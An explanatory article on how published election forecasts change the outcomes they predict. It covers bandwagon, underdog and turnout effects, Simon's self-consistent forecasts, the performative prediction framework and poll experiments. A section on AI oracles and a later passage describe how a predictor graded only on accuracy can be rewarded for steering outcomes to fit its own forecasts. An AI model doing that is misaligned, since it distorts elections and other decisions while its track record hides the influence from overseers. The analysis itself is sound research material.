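# When AI forecasts shift the outcomes they forecast: evidence from election polling

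## How a published forecast can change a vote

An election forecast predicts who will win an election, or by how much. Newspapers, broadcasters and betting sites publish forecasts throughout a campaign, where voters can see them. A forecast may lead a voter to switch candidate, make a point of voting, or decide not to bother. Machine learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for a prediction that changes the probability of what it predicts. Elections are convenient for studying this effect because polls are frequent, results are exact, and political scientists have argued about the influence of polls since the 1930s.

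### Polls, chances and prices

In an opinion poll, pollsters ask a sample of people how they intend to vote and report the share for each candidate, such as 52% and 48%. Most readers take these shares as a forecast, although they describe opinion on the days of the interviews. In an exit poll, pollsters ask people who have just voted, and broadcasters use the answers to estimate the result before the count. In a country with several time zones, this estimate can come out while other people are still on their way to vote.

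A probabilistic forecast gives each candidate's chance of winning. Forecasters such as the American site FiveThirtyEight combine many polls in a statistical model, sometimes with economic data and past results, and work out how often each candidate would win. In prediction markets, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for instance, $1 if a named candidate wins, and people commonly read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) caution in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts* that this reading is not entirely straightforward. During the 2020 US campaign, market prices implied that Joe Biden had a 50–60% chance of winning, while models based on polls gave him 70–90%.

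A small lead in share can be a large lead in chance. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, gives an example in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). Suppose the polls put a candidate at 52% of the two-party vote with a standard error, the typical size of a miss, of 2 points. A tie is then exactly one standard error away. If errors follow a bell curve, the candidate's chance of winning the popular vote is

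Φ((52 − 50) / 2) = Φ(1) ≈ 0.84,

where Φ(z) is the proportion of the curve that lies below a point z standard errors above its centre. So "52%" and "84%" express the same forecast. A newspaper would once have printed the first with a margin of error of 4 points and called the race a statistical dead heat; the second sounds close to settled. The chance also depends heavily on how much error the forecaster allows for. Gelman and colleagues cite research in which American state polls missed by about twice their stated margin, and if the standard error in the example doubles to 4 points, the same 52% gives a chance of only 69%. Readers who mistake a chance for a share go badly wrong: 60% of the vote is a landslide, while a 60% chance is not far from a coin toss.

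Forecasts can also move other forecasts. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, faulty inferences from partial counts led FiveThirtyEight's live model to briefly give the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives, which they lost. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) shows that Republican odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50% during the same period, and that yields on US government bonds jumped by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The link is inferred from timing, and traders could also have been reacting to the partial counts, but little else was happening that might explain the jump.

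### How voters react

Showing that one side is ahead can win it more support, which is called a bandwagon effect. Schmitt-Beck (2016), in the encyclopedia entry *Bandwagon Effect*, describes it as public opinion acting on itself, and notes that careful studies have usually found weak effects that depend on circumstances. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, list several motives besides the wish to celebrate with the winners that the name suggests. Voters may feel that a party doing well has earned support. They may also take its lead as a sign of quality, assuming that other people have studied the candidates more closely, which is a useful shortcut for those who know little about politics. The study's evidence favours this shortcut over the wish to belong.

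The underdog effect is the reverse of the bandwagon effect. A side gains support because a published forecast shows it behind. Sympathy is the obvious motive. Lammers and colleagues add a dislike of letting one party take everything and the appeal of belonging to a small group that struggles against the odds.

Strategic voting means leaving one's favourite candidate for another with a better chance, to avoid a worse result. It requires at least three candidates. If a poll has A on 40%, B on 38% and C on 22%, a supporter of C who most wants to keep A out has a reason to vote for B. Meffert (2011) points out that such voting usually requires a close race and fairly accurate, current information about the parties' chances, which polls supply. But another supporter of C may most want to keep B out, and so have a reason to vote for A. In the totals, this vote for A looks the same as a bandwagon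 vote, although the person who cast it had no interest in joining a majority. This ambiguity doesn't arise when there are only two candidates.

A forecast can also change who votes at all, which is a turnout effect. Political scientists often write the decision as a sum. In the version that William Riker and Peter Ordeshook published in 1968, a person should vote if

P × B + D > C,

where P is the perceived probability of casting the deciding vote, B the benefit if the preferred side wins, D the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty, and C the cost in time and trouble. A forecast works on P. If the race looks decided, P falls towards zero, and people whose sense of duty does not cover the cost stay at home; if it looks close, P rises and some of them go.

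The standard objection is that among millions of voters P, the chance that one vote decides the election, is tiny whatever the polls show. Gelman replies that B, the benefit of the better candidate winning, can be huge for a voter who cares about the whole country. B grows with the number of people affected, while P shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of voters, so their product depends on how close the race is but not on the size of the electorate. Westwood and colleagues argue from psychology that people overrate rare but vivid possibilities, and may keep believing their vote could matter as long as the outcome seems uncertain. Both arguments make it plausible that closeness raises turnout, but neither establishes it, and Hoffman, Morgan and Raymond found no evidence for it in two large American field experiments.

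A forecast's effect on turnout can also help either candidate. Supporters of the leader may not bother to vote, which helps the trailing candidate. Hillary Clinton suspected this happened in 2016, and complained afterwards that people kept hearing "she has an 88% chance to win". But supporters of the trailing candidate may also give up, which helps the leader.

### Parties, donors and the press

Published polls may also affect where parties campaign hardest. Before the British general election of 2015, Lord Ashcroft, a businessman and former Conservative treasurer, commissioned and published polls in 167 individual constituencies, which had been rare in Britain. In *Learning on the job*, Hartman, Pattie and Johnston (2017) measured campaign effort by candidates' declared spending. Parties tended to campaign harder where Ashcroft had polled than in otherwise similar seats, and the closer the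 poll, the more they spent. But Ashcroft had not picked the seats at random. The average winning margin at the previous election was 10.5 points in the polled seats and 21.3 in the rest, so some of the extra effort may reflect local knowledge that the seat was competitive.

One of their cases is Croydon Central, where the sitting Conservative, Gavin Barwell, trailed in the first two polls. His campaign responded by raising another £90,000 and sending tailored leaflets to groups of voters it thought it could win over. When a third poll put Barwell ahead, the campaign worried that supporters would think the result was settled and stay at home. He held the seat, but by less than the last poll had suggested. Close polls in Sheffield Hallam, where the deputy prime minister was defending a seat, may also have drawn Labour resources away from seats the party needed to defend. *Campaigning on the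 ability to govern* finds that parties in European multiparty elections are more likely to stress their competence to govern when they are in a stronger polling position.

Some candidates raise more money when their chances seem to improve. *The Vicious Cycle* (Shelton and Feigenbaum, 2013) compared contributions and spending in US presidential primaries with prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a prediction market. Many candidates' receipts responded to changes in their market price, and their spending in turn raised the price, with diminishing returns. The feedback ran in both directions when an outsider broke through from obscurity. The worry is that a good candidate can stay obscure because low expectations discourage donations and the lack of money keeps expectations low. But prices also move after debates and early primaries, which might attract donors even without a forecast. *Effects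 of Horse-Race Coverage on Campaign Coffers* (Mutz, 1995) examined published information more directly, by studying how media portrayals of public support affected potential contributors to the four leading Democratic candidates of 1988. Shelton and Feigenbaum read Mutz's work as showing that fundraising depended on whether coverage portrayed a candidate as gaining or losing support.

Journalists cover leading and trailing candidates differently. The Journalist's Resource's *‘Horse race’ reporting of elections can harm voters, candidates, news outlets* (2019) quotes the political scientist Thomas Patterson, who found that reporting on the state of the race tends to be favorable to the leader, unless that candidate is losing ground. Weak polls can also keep a candidate out of the news. John Kirch, cited in the same review, counted newspaper editorials on the 2013 election for governor of Virginia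 and found that 28.8% mentioned the Libertarian candidate, compared with 91.9% for the Republican and 73.9% for the Democrat. Kirch attributes part of this neglect to the habit of judging candidates by polls and fundraising.

### Why the totals can hide an effect

These reactions can cancel out. Suppose that without a poll, 520 of 1,000 voters would choose A and 480 would choose B. A poll then shows A ahead, and 30 of B's supporters switch to A because A is leading, while 30 of A's supporters switch to B out of sympathy. The result is still 520 to 480, although 60 people have changed their vote. Lammers and colleagues think this may be why studies of aggregate results have found mixed support for both effects. If all that matters is who won, this poll did no harm, but the effects of the next one may not cancel, because the balance depends on who reads it and how they feel about the candidates.

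A harder problem is telling whether a poll influenced the vote or only predicted it accurately. Comparing the final polls with the results cannot settle this. Suppose the last poll gives A 54% and A then wins 54%. Perhaps 54% of voters favoured A all along and ignored the poll. Or perhaps only 52% did, the poll was two points too high, and its publication won A the other two points. The published record is the same in both cases. A miss is no easier to interpret. If A ends up with 51%, the poll may have been bad, or it may have been right when it came out and have made A's supporters complacent. Separating these possibilities requires knowing what share A would have won had nobody seen the poll, which cannot be observed once the poll is published.

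In *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the machine-learning research, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) draw the same distinction for predictive models in general. A model can score well by learning, which means fitting the world as it is, or by steering, which means changing the world so that its predictions do better. A track record of accuracy doesn't separate the two, so a poll that was two points out when published but came true through steering gets a perfect score.

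Researchers also can't isolate a poll's effect by comparing people who saw it with people who did not, because those who follow polls tend to care about politics and would vote more often anyway. Comparing polled places with unpolled ones has the same problem, as the Ashcroft polls illustrate, because pollsters choose places where the race is tight, and a tight race can raise spending and turnout even without a poll.

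Experiments can isolate a forecast's effect by randomly choosing which participants see it, or which version they see. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in party, interest in politics and everything else, so a difference in their later choices that is too large to be chance must come from the forecast. These experiments are usually less realistic than an election. Participants may be choosing between invented candidates, or saying they intend to vote without having to follow through. An experiment on individuals also leaves out the donors, parties and reporters who would react to a real forecast, and during a live campaign the comparison group can read the polls elsewhere.

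A natural experiment uses an accident or a change of law to compare people who did and did not receive some information. Lammers and colleagues mention an accident in Brazil in 2018, when technical faults left some people voting after officials had begun to announce results, and a change of law in India, where a ban on publishing polls took effect in different states at different times. The votes and the stakes are real, but the comparison is reliable only if the groups don't differ in other ways that affect their votes. If the faults in Brazil occurred mainly where one candidate was already strong, or if hours in a queue changed people's votes, the gap between early and late voters would not measure the effect of the news. Researchers can check how the same places voted at earlier elections, and whether people who waited without learning any results behaved differently.

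### AI predictors and oracles

An AI predictor is an AI system that outputs forecasts, such as the chance that a candidate wins. In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, so it can affect the world only through its answers. This limit is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because a pollster also does nothing except publish answers, and every reaction described above begins with a published answer.

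Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give examples from systems already in use. When a model predicts that a visitor will like a video, the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, so the prediction helps to fulfil itself. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. Neither effect would have occurred if the predictions had stayed private. The difficulty lies in how people use the output, so a better model does not remove it.

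Suppose a party manager asks an oracle whether a marginal seat is lost. The oracle says yes, the manager sends the volunteers elsewhere, and the party loses the seat. The loss matches the answer, but it does not show that the seat was beyond saving when the manager asked. If the developers then grade and train the system only on whether its answers match outcomes, they reward a forecast that brought about its own success as much as one that would have been right anyway. This can happen even if nobody designed the system to influence elections.

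## Whether a public forecast can still be right: the theory

Long before machine learning, economists debated whether a published forecast could be right. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern claimed that economists could not forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, his reason was that a forecast published with authority and reach would itself cause economic activity, and so change the outcome. Publishing a forecast of a natural event, such as an eclipse, does not change the event.

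Adjusting a forecast for voters' reaction to it does not obviously make it right. Suppose a pollster finds candidate A at 52%, but expects that publishing this figure would make some of A's supporters complacent and cut the result to 51%. If the pollster publishes 51% instead, fewer supporters become complacent, and the result is no longer 51%. The pollster then has to correct the forecast again, which changes the reaction again.

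In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the "self-fulfilling prophecy", with the example of a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a rumour that it is failing. The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, Oedipus's father abandons him as a baby because of a prophecy that his son will kill him, so Oedipus does not recognise his father when he later kills him. Predictions can also be self-defeating. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give medical examples of both kinds. A model's prediction that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A prediction that a patient will soon be back in hospital can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient out.

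All these cases show that a forecast can change what happens. Morgenstern's claim is stronger, because it requires every possible forecast to go wrong, including one that allows for people's reaction to it.

### The answer of 1954

In 1954 Herbert Simon argued that a public election forecast can in principle be correct even if it causes bandwagon or underdog effects. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani separately made the same argument about prices that year. The argument uses a reaction function, which gives the outcome for each forecast that might be published. If R(p) is the share of the vote candidate A wins after a pollster publishes a forecast of p, the forecast is correct when R(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point of R. Here it is a self-consistent forecast, meaning one that is still correct after people react to it.

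Such a forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps. The graph fits in a square, with the published forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both running from 0 to 100%. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, the result equals the forecast. At the left edge the forecast is 0, and A's share can't be less than that, so the graph starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the forecast is 100%, and A's share can't be more than that, so the graph ends on or below the diagonal. Because the graph has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is right.

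This answers the worry about endless corrections, since the pollster can go straight to the point where the lines meet. But the proof doesn't locate that point, and to find it the pollster has to know how voters would react to forecasts that nobody has published.

### Votes are whole numbers

The Norwegian algebraist Karl Egil Aubert attacked Simon's proof in 1982. According to MacTutor's *Karl Egil Aubert*, he objected that Simon had no right to use continuous variables, and that mathematics alone can't establish facts about the world, even facts about what is possible. He also called the proof redundant, because experience already shows that published election predictions can come true. He complained, too, that Simon had used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, an advanced result, when the intermediate value theorem from ordinary calculus would do.

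Simon replied, and in a 1983 response Aubert describes him as believing that any mathematical deduction from empirical premises leads to conclusions that hold in reality. This is an opponent's summary and may not do Simon justice. Aubert called the belief a misconception, and especially unwarranted here because the continuity of the reaction function was "empirically meaningless". His criticism came from a wider grievance. In *Karl Aubert on mathematical modelling* (1984), he suggests that social scientists are tempted to imitate physics, and that citing a deep theorem is an excellent way to silence a colleague.

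The dispute was still going in 1997, when Simon returned to it in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction*. In 1998 the cosmologist John D. Barrow argued in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. He wanted to explain how textbooks could include Simon's result when Popper and Donald MacKay had theorems that rule out predictions of this kind.

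Aubert and Barrow are right that the graph of R is a row of dots, which can cross the diagonal without any dot landing on it. How much this matters depends on how far apart the dots are. Suppose a pollster publishes to the nearest tenth of a point, or 1,000 votes in an electorate of a million, and changing the published figure by a tenth of a point never moves the result by more than 500 votes. Somewhere on the scale, the result goes from at or above the forecast at one figure to at or below it at the next. Between those two figures the gap between result and forecast changes by at most 1,500 votes, so for one of them the gap is no more than 750. The pollster can therefore get within a tenth of a point of the result, though perhaps not exactly right.

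Large jumps are more serious. Suppose a party sends volunteers to a seat only if the published forecast puts its candidate below 50%, and the candidate gets 51% with the volunteers and 49% without them. Any forecast below 50% then leads to a result of 51%, and any forecast of 50% or more leads to 49%. Every forecast of the share is wrong, and every forecast that names a winner names the wrong one, so Morgenstern's pessimism is justified in this seat. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that school counsellors often follow a similar rule, giving extra attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold.

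Aubert's remark about experience is fair. Published polls have often been right, so publication doesn't always spoil a forecast. But they may have been right because voters hardly react to them, which leaves open what would happen if voters reacted strongly. Simon's theorem shows that Morgenstern's conclusion doesn't follow merely from the fact that people react, though it can't show that any real electorate reacts smoothly.

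### A worked example

Suppose two candidates, A and B, are standing, and

V = s + k(p − 0.5),

where s is A's share if there is no poll, p the share that a poll publishes for A, V the share A then wins, and k the strength of the reaction. A positive k is a bandwagon effect and a negative k an underdog effect. With k = 0.2, each point by which the poll puts A above 50% wins A another fifth of a point. The values of k here are only illustrative, since its true size is a matter for experiments and real elections.

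Setting V equal to p and solving gives the self-consistent forecast:

p* = 0.5 + (s − 0.5) / (1 − k).

If s is 0.52 and k is 0.2, p* is 0.5 + 0.02/0.8 = 0.525. If the pollster publishes 52.5%, the reaction adds half a point to A's 52% and the forecast comes true. With k = −0.2, p* is 0.5 + 0.02/1.2, or about 0.517. A wins in both cases, as A would have without a poll. As long as k is below 1, a self-consistent forecast can widen or narrow A's lead but can't make A lose.

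If a pollster ignored the reaction and published 52%, A would win 52.4% with the bandwagon effect and 51.6% with the underdog effect. Either way, the forecast would be off by 0.4 points, which is small compared with the usual errors of polling.

With k = 0.2, the chain of corrections also settles quickly. A pollster who kept replacing the forecast with the result it would produce would go from 52% to 52.4%, 52.48% and 52.496%, approaching 52.5%. With k = −1.5, an implausibly strong underdog effect, the forecasts would go from 52% to 49%, 53.5% and 46.75%, and the swings would keep growing. A correct forecast of 50.8% still exists in that case, and a pollster who knew s and k could calculate it directly and publish it.

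A mistaken poll can change the winner. Let s be 0.505 and k be 0.3, so that A would narrowly win without a poll, and suppose a poll wrongly puts A on 48%. Then

V = 0.505 + 0.3 × (0.48 − 0.5) = 0.499,

and B wins. The poll was 2.5 points below A's real support, but afterwards it looks better than that, because it missed the result by only 1.9 points and named the right winner. With an underdog effect of the same size, k = −0.3, the dangerous mistake is to exaggerate A's lead. A poll of 52% would again bring A down to 49.9%. That poll was right about who was ahead until people read it.

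The result that A still wins after an accurate forecast depends heavily on the assumption that voters compare A's forecast share with 50%. They may instead compare it with the share they expected. Suppose everyone expected A to get 55%. Then only a poll of 55% leaves votes unchanged, and the formula becomes V = s + k(p − 0.55). With s = 0.505 and k = 0.3, the self-consistent forecast is about 48.6%. Publishing that accurate forecast makes A lose an election that A would have won with 50.5% of the vote without a poll.

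The formula also assumes that everyone sees the same poll and believes it, and that the pollster knows both s and k. Real pollsters estimate s with some error and know little about k. A pollster who adjusts for the wrong k may do worse than one who doesn't adjust.

### More than one correct forecast

The reaction function may not be a straight line. Voters may respond strongly to a poll near 50% and hardly care whether a landslide is 60% or 65%. The graph is then S-shaped and can meet the diagonal more than once.

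A rough version of this keeps the formula but limits the reaction to 6 points in either direction. Let s be 0.51 and k be 2, so that near 50% each point in the poll moves the result by two points. Three forecasts are then self-consistent. If the pollster publishes 57%, A gains the maximum 6 points on top of 51% and wins with 57%. If the pollster publishes 49%, A loses two points and finishes on 49%. If the pollster publishes 45%, A loses the maximum 6 points and finishes on 45%. A would have won narrowly without a poll, but can win comfortably, lose narrowly or lose badly depending on which of these forecasts is published, and the forecast would be correct in each case.

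The forecast of 49% is unstable. If the pollster publishes 49.5%, the result is 50%. If the pollster then publishes each result as the next forecast, the results rise to 51%, 53% and finally 57%, where they stay. If the pollster starts at 48.5% instead, the results end at 45%.

This can only happen if the graph is steeper than the diagonal somewhere, so that an extra point in the forecast moves the result by more than a point. The race must also be fairly close. In this example, if A had more than 53% without a poll, only one self-consistent forecast would remain, and A would win.

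Strategic voting could plausibly cause such steep reactions. Suppose candidate A has 40% of the vote, and the 60% who want to keep A out are split evenly between B and C. If a poll shows B slightly ahead of C, C's supporters may switch to B, who then wins. C could win in the same way if the poll showed C slightly ahead. Accuracy doesn't favor either outcome, so a forecaster would need some other rule to choose between them.

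### When one vote matters

The sign of k is still undetermined. When people react to a forecast by changing whether they vote, the sign depends partly on P, the chance of casting the deciding vote in Riker and Ordeshook's model. If a coin toss settles ties, an extra vote for B can change the result only when the other votes are tied or leave B one vote behind.

P falls quickly as a race becomes lopsided. Suppose 1,000 other people vote, each choosing A independently with the same probability. They tie in about 1 in 40 elections if that probability is 50%, 1 in 88 if it is 52%, and 1 in 6,000 if it is 55%. A voter who learns that A has 55% support rather than 50% therefore loses nearly all of the incentive to vote that comes from the chance of affecting the result. In practice, P falls more slowly because polls leave the true level of support uncertain.

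Supporters of both candidates lose this reason almost equally, because breaking a tie matters as much to one side as to the other. The trailing side keeps slightly more of it, since its candidate is more likely to be exactly one vote short. But with A at 52%, a vote for B is only about 4% more likely to be decisive than a vote for A.

Which side gains therefore depends mostly on how many people on each side are close to staying at home. Suppose 520 people support A and 480 support B, and all of them would vote if the race looked close, but a poll makes it look settled. If a tenth of each side stays at home, A wins by 468 to 432, the same share as before. If a fifth of A's supporters stay at home but only a twentieth of B's, B wins by 456 to 416. If those proportions are reversed, A wins by 494 to 384. The model allows all three results, because the sense of duty, the effort of voting and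 the stakes may differ between the two sides.

Turnout also involves feedback. If A's supporters stay at home because A looks safe, the race becomes close, which gives them a reason to vote. In 1983 Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal analysed turnout as a game in which each person's best decision depends on who else will vote. At an equilibrium, people's expectations about turnout stay correct when everyone acts on them, as with a self-consistent forecast. The game can have several equilibria, so even a complete description of the voters may not determine who turns out.

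### Performative prediction

Machine learning developers usually train a model on past data and assume that deploying it won't change future data. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt dropped this assumption. In their framework, the distribution of the data, D(θ), depends on the deployed model's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as likely to default. The bank charges the applicant a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. The rule that links θ to D(θ) plays the same role as Simon's reaction function, but it covers a population of individual cases rather than a single total.

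The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that appear after its own deployment:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The parameters appear twice because the model makes the predictions and affects the data used to test them. A model is performatively stable if, once it is deployed, no other model would do better on the resulting data. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which measures a model's errors on the data that its own deployment would produce.

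Developers can check stability fairly easily by collecting data after deployment, training a new model on them, and seeing whether it does better than the deployed one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the developers never see data that would give them a reason to change their minds. Checking optimality is harder because it requires knowing how the world would have responded to models that nobody deployed. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, add that neither property implies the other in general, although under some conditions a stable model is close to the optimum.

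In the worked example the difference doesn't arise, because a self-consistent forecast of the share has no error at all. It appears when the outcome remains uncertain. Let p be the published chance that A wins, and g the real chance after publication. If the grade is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the average error is

(p − g)² + g(1 − g).

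The term (p − g)² is the penalty for publishing a chance that differs from the real one. The term g(1 − g) reflects how uncertain the race is, and is largest when g is 50%. A forecaster can therefore improve the grade by making the race less uncertain. Suppose g = 0.5 + 0.8(p − 0.5). A forecast of 50% is self-consistent and stable, with an error of 0.25. A forecast of 100% raises A's real chance to 90%. It is overconfident, but its error is lower, at 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A forecast of 0% has the same error, because it lowers A's real chance to 10%.

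With a straight-line reaction like this one, moving away from 50% improves the grade once the slope is above 0.5. The slope can exceed 0.5 in a close race because a small change in votes greatly changes each candidate's chances. In a level race with a standard error of 2 points, as in Gelman's example, if publishing 84% rather than 50% won A just one extra point of the vote, A's real chance would rise from 50% to about 69%. The real chance would rise 19 points for a 34-point rise in the published chance, a slope of about 0.56.

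The usual remedy for changing data is to retrain the model. Under performativity this means repeatedly fitting the best model to the data that followed the last one, much like the pollster's chain of corrections. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the furthest the distribution can move for each unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β measures how strongly a change in the data shifts the direction in which training pushes the model. So the reaction has to be weak compared with how clearly the data identify the best model. Each round of retraining then leaves at most εβ/γ of the previous distance to the stable model. In the formula for V, with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the absolute value of k, so the condition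 is that k lies between −1 and 1. With k = 0.2, each round removes four-fifths of the remaining error, which is why the sequence from 52% to 52.5% converged so quickly.

This result applies only loosely to elections. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that in the basic framework, people respond to each model as if it were the first. That may be roughly true of drivers who use a traffic forecast every day, but an electorate votes once, and by the next election the candidates and many voters are different.

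### Calibrated and uninformative

The 1954 proof and the retraining theorem both assume that reactions to a forecast have no sudden jumps. Calibration, a weaker kind of accuracy, is possible without this assumption. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Perdomo proves that an algorithm that can choose among forecasts at random can always learn to make calibrated forecasts efficiently, however outcomes respond to them.

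The method treats the world as an opponent that sees each forecast before deciding the outcome. In each round, the algorithm uses its past errors in similar cases to pick a forecast that keeps those errors from building up in one direction. After n rounds it has produced n forecasting rules, and the final forecaster picks one of them at random for each forecast. The final forecaster's calibration error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data cuts it to a tenth. This is about as fast as when forecasts don't affect outcomes.

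Perdomo's example shows why the forecaster needs the randomness. The real chance of an event is one percentage point above the published chance if the forecaster publishes 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise, so no single figure is right. But a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a figure just above it will be too low half the time and too high the other half, and the errors cancel on average.

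That forecaster is also useless, because it always announces about 50% for an event that happens about half the time. Its average squared error is about 0.25, and no fixed forecast could do worse here. Announcing 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01, because the outcome would then match the forecast 99 times in 100. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them.

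The forecaster with the lower error has decided the election, and it scores equally well whichever candidate it picks, which is a strange thing to want from an election forecaster. But Perdomo's comparison deliberately considers only accuracy, and Perdomo argues that the scoring should reflect what a prediction is for. A prediction's whole purpose can be to change the outcome. A school succeeds, for example, when it predicts that a student won't graduate and the extra teaching that follows proves the prediction wrong.

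Fybish and Susnjak describe two opposing attitudes to these effects, drawn from Khosrowi's work. The mitigation view is that forecasters should model people's reactions and correct for them, as a pollster would by publishing a self-consistent forecast. The appraisal view is that the effects may be welcome. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because mitigation can remove real benefits, while appraisal lets the forecaster's values shape the model and can destroy its credibility. The objection to appraisal is especially strong in elections, because voters disagree about who should win, whereas nearly everyone wants the student to graduate.

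## Experiments on whether polls change whom people support

The worked example used invented values of k, the number of points by which a candidate's vote moves for each extra point in the published poll. Researchers can estimate k by showing different people different poll figures and comparing what they then say or do. For decades, the results of such experiments conflicted even on whether k was positive or negative, with some showing movement towards the leader and others towards the loser. Hardmeier (2008) combined the older studies in a meta-analysis. In *How Election Polls Shape Voting Behaviour*, Dahlgaard, Hansen and colleagues (2017) think the older results lean towards a bandwagon effect, in which people move towards the leader. They attribute the inconsistency to small samples, which made the results more subject to chance, and note that almost all the studies came from countries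 with a few large parties, such as the United States, Britain and Canada.

Part of the confusion was over what counts as a bandwagon effect. Drawing on Barnfield's 2020 review, Lammers and colleagues separate conversion, in which people change whom they support, from turnout effects. They also separate reactions to a party's standing in the polls from reactions to its recent rise or fall. Experiments on conversion usually show people either the standing or the change, and the two may have different effects.

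### Support for policies

For *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies* (2014), David Rothschild and Neil Malhotra asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for three policies in a referendum: fewer troops in Afghanistan, more free trade agreements, and public funding of election campaigns. After fifteen questions on other subjects, each respondent read what percentage of Americans supported each policy, supposedly according to the best available polls. The researchers had drawn these figures at random between 20% and 80%. The respondents then answered the referendum questions again, and learned the true figures at the end.

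After controlling for respondents' first answers, seeing 80% instead of 20% raised support by 8.1 points, with a standard error of 2.3. Dividing this by the 60-point difference between the two figures gives a k of about 0.14. At that rate, a three-point move in the polls, which is closer to what readers see during a campaign, would shift support by about 0.4 points. Every respondent saw a figure, so the experiment measures how support changes as the figure rises, but it can't show how seeing a poll compares with seeing none.

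The average combines very different responses. Respondents who started at exactly 50%, with no leaning either way, moved by an estimated 18.8 points, while those who had been certain hardly moved. Mehrabian (1998), in *Effects of poll reports on voter preferences*, similarly found in two earlier experiments that polls influenced everyone except voters with very strong preferences.

The effect also varied by issue. It was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for Afghanistan and 3.5 for campaign funding, and only the effect for free trade was statistically significant. Rothschild and Malhotra suggest that people had less to guide their views on trade. Strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by 26 points on Afghanistan and 20 on campaign funding, but by only 4 on trade. In a follow-up survey, the median guess at public support for free trade was exactly 50%, probably because many respondents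 had no idea. This explanation is plausible, but each issue's estimate has a standard error of more than 4 points, so even the gap between trade and campaign funding may be due to chance.

Rothschild and Malhotra warn that polls could set off cascades, in which a majority attracts supporters, the next poll reports a bigger majority, and that attracts still more. Their own estimate suggests that such a cascade would soon run out. Suppose 60% of people would support a policy without any poll, and each point by which the published figure exceeds 50% adds 0.14 points of support (k = 0.14). Support would level off at 0.5 + 0.1/0.86, or 61.6%, where the published figure matches actual support, so repeated polls would add only 1.6 points in total.

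Arnesen's *The problem of feedback loops* describes a Norwegian experiment that tested directly for cascades. In late 2015, he and three colleagues divided a national survey panel into successive groups. People in each group saw how the previous group had answered, while a parallel group answered the same question without that information. About nine in ten agreed that measles vaccination should be compulsory, and about six in ten agreed that Norway should take more Syrian refugees than it had planned. Seeing the earlier answers made no difference to either result.

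This counts against a runaway cascade but is compatible with a small k. The refugee question dominated the news at the time, so many people had presumably made up their minds. The figures were also genuine, and probably close to what people expected. If a figure surprised someone by ten points, a k of 0.14 would shift that person's answer by only 1.4 points, which a survey could easily miss. Arnesen found that people who revised their idea of what others thought about vaccination tended to revise their own opinion too. But these people were not randomly assigned to revise their ideas, so they may have been easier to persuade in general. In *Exploring the effects of polls on public opinion*, Toff (2018) presents further evidence that reports of public support for a policy can reinforce that support under certain conditions.

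### Parties and candidates

Dahlgaard and colleagues studied parties that voters already knew. In January 2014 they randomly divided 3,011 Danes into five groups. Four groups each read a different invented newspaper article about a poll, and the fifth read nothing. One article reported a five-point gain for the Social Democrats and another a five-point loss. The other two reported a two-point gain or a two-point loss for the Conservatives. The Social Democrats were actually polling at about 21% and the Conservatives at about 4%. Each article included a graph and comments from a professor of political science, and stayed on the screen for at least 30 seconds. Everyone then said how they would vote if an election were held the next day.

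For both parties, people who had read about a gain were significantly more likely to choose the party than people who had read about a loss. The comparison with people who had read nothing is less clear. When the researchers combined the two parties, news of a gain raised support significantly and news of a loss had no detectable effect. They report that the effect is strongest in the positive direction, but the difference between the two effects could easily have been due to chance. *Are Polls and Probabilities Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a working-paper version of the American policy study, reports the opposite pattern, in which low figures reduced support for a policy and high figures did not raise it, so neither asymmetry looks secure.

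The Danish effect may have been large. With about 600 people in each group, the Social Democrats' support had to differ by roughly four points between readers of the good and bad news to be statistically significant. The invented polls were ten points apart, so k would be about 0.4 or higher. That probably overstates the effect of the poll numbers alone. An experiment of this size detects only large differences, so those it detects tend to be exaggerated. The readers also saw a journalist's account, a professor's interpretation and, for the Social Democrats, a graph whose axis did not start at zero. The researchers accepted this mixture because newspapers present polls that way.

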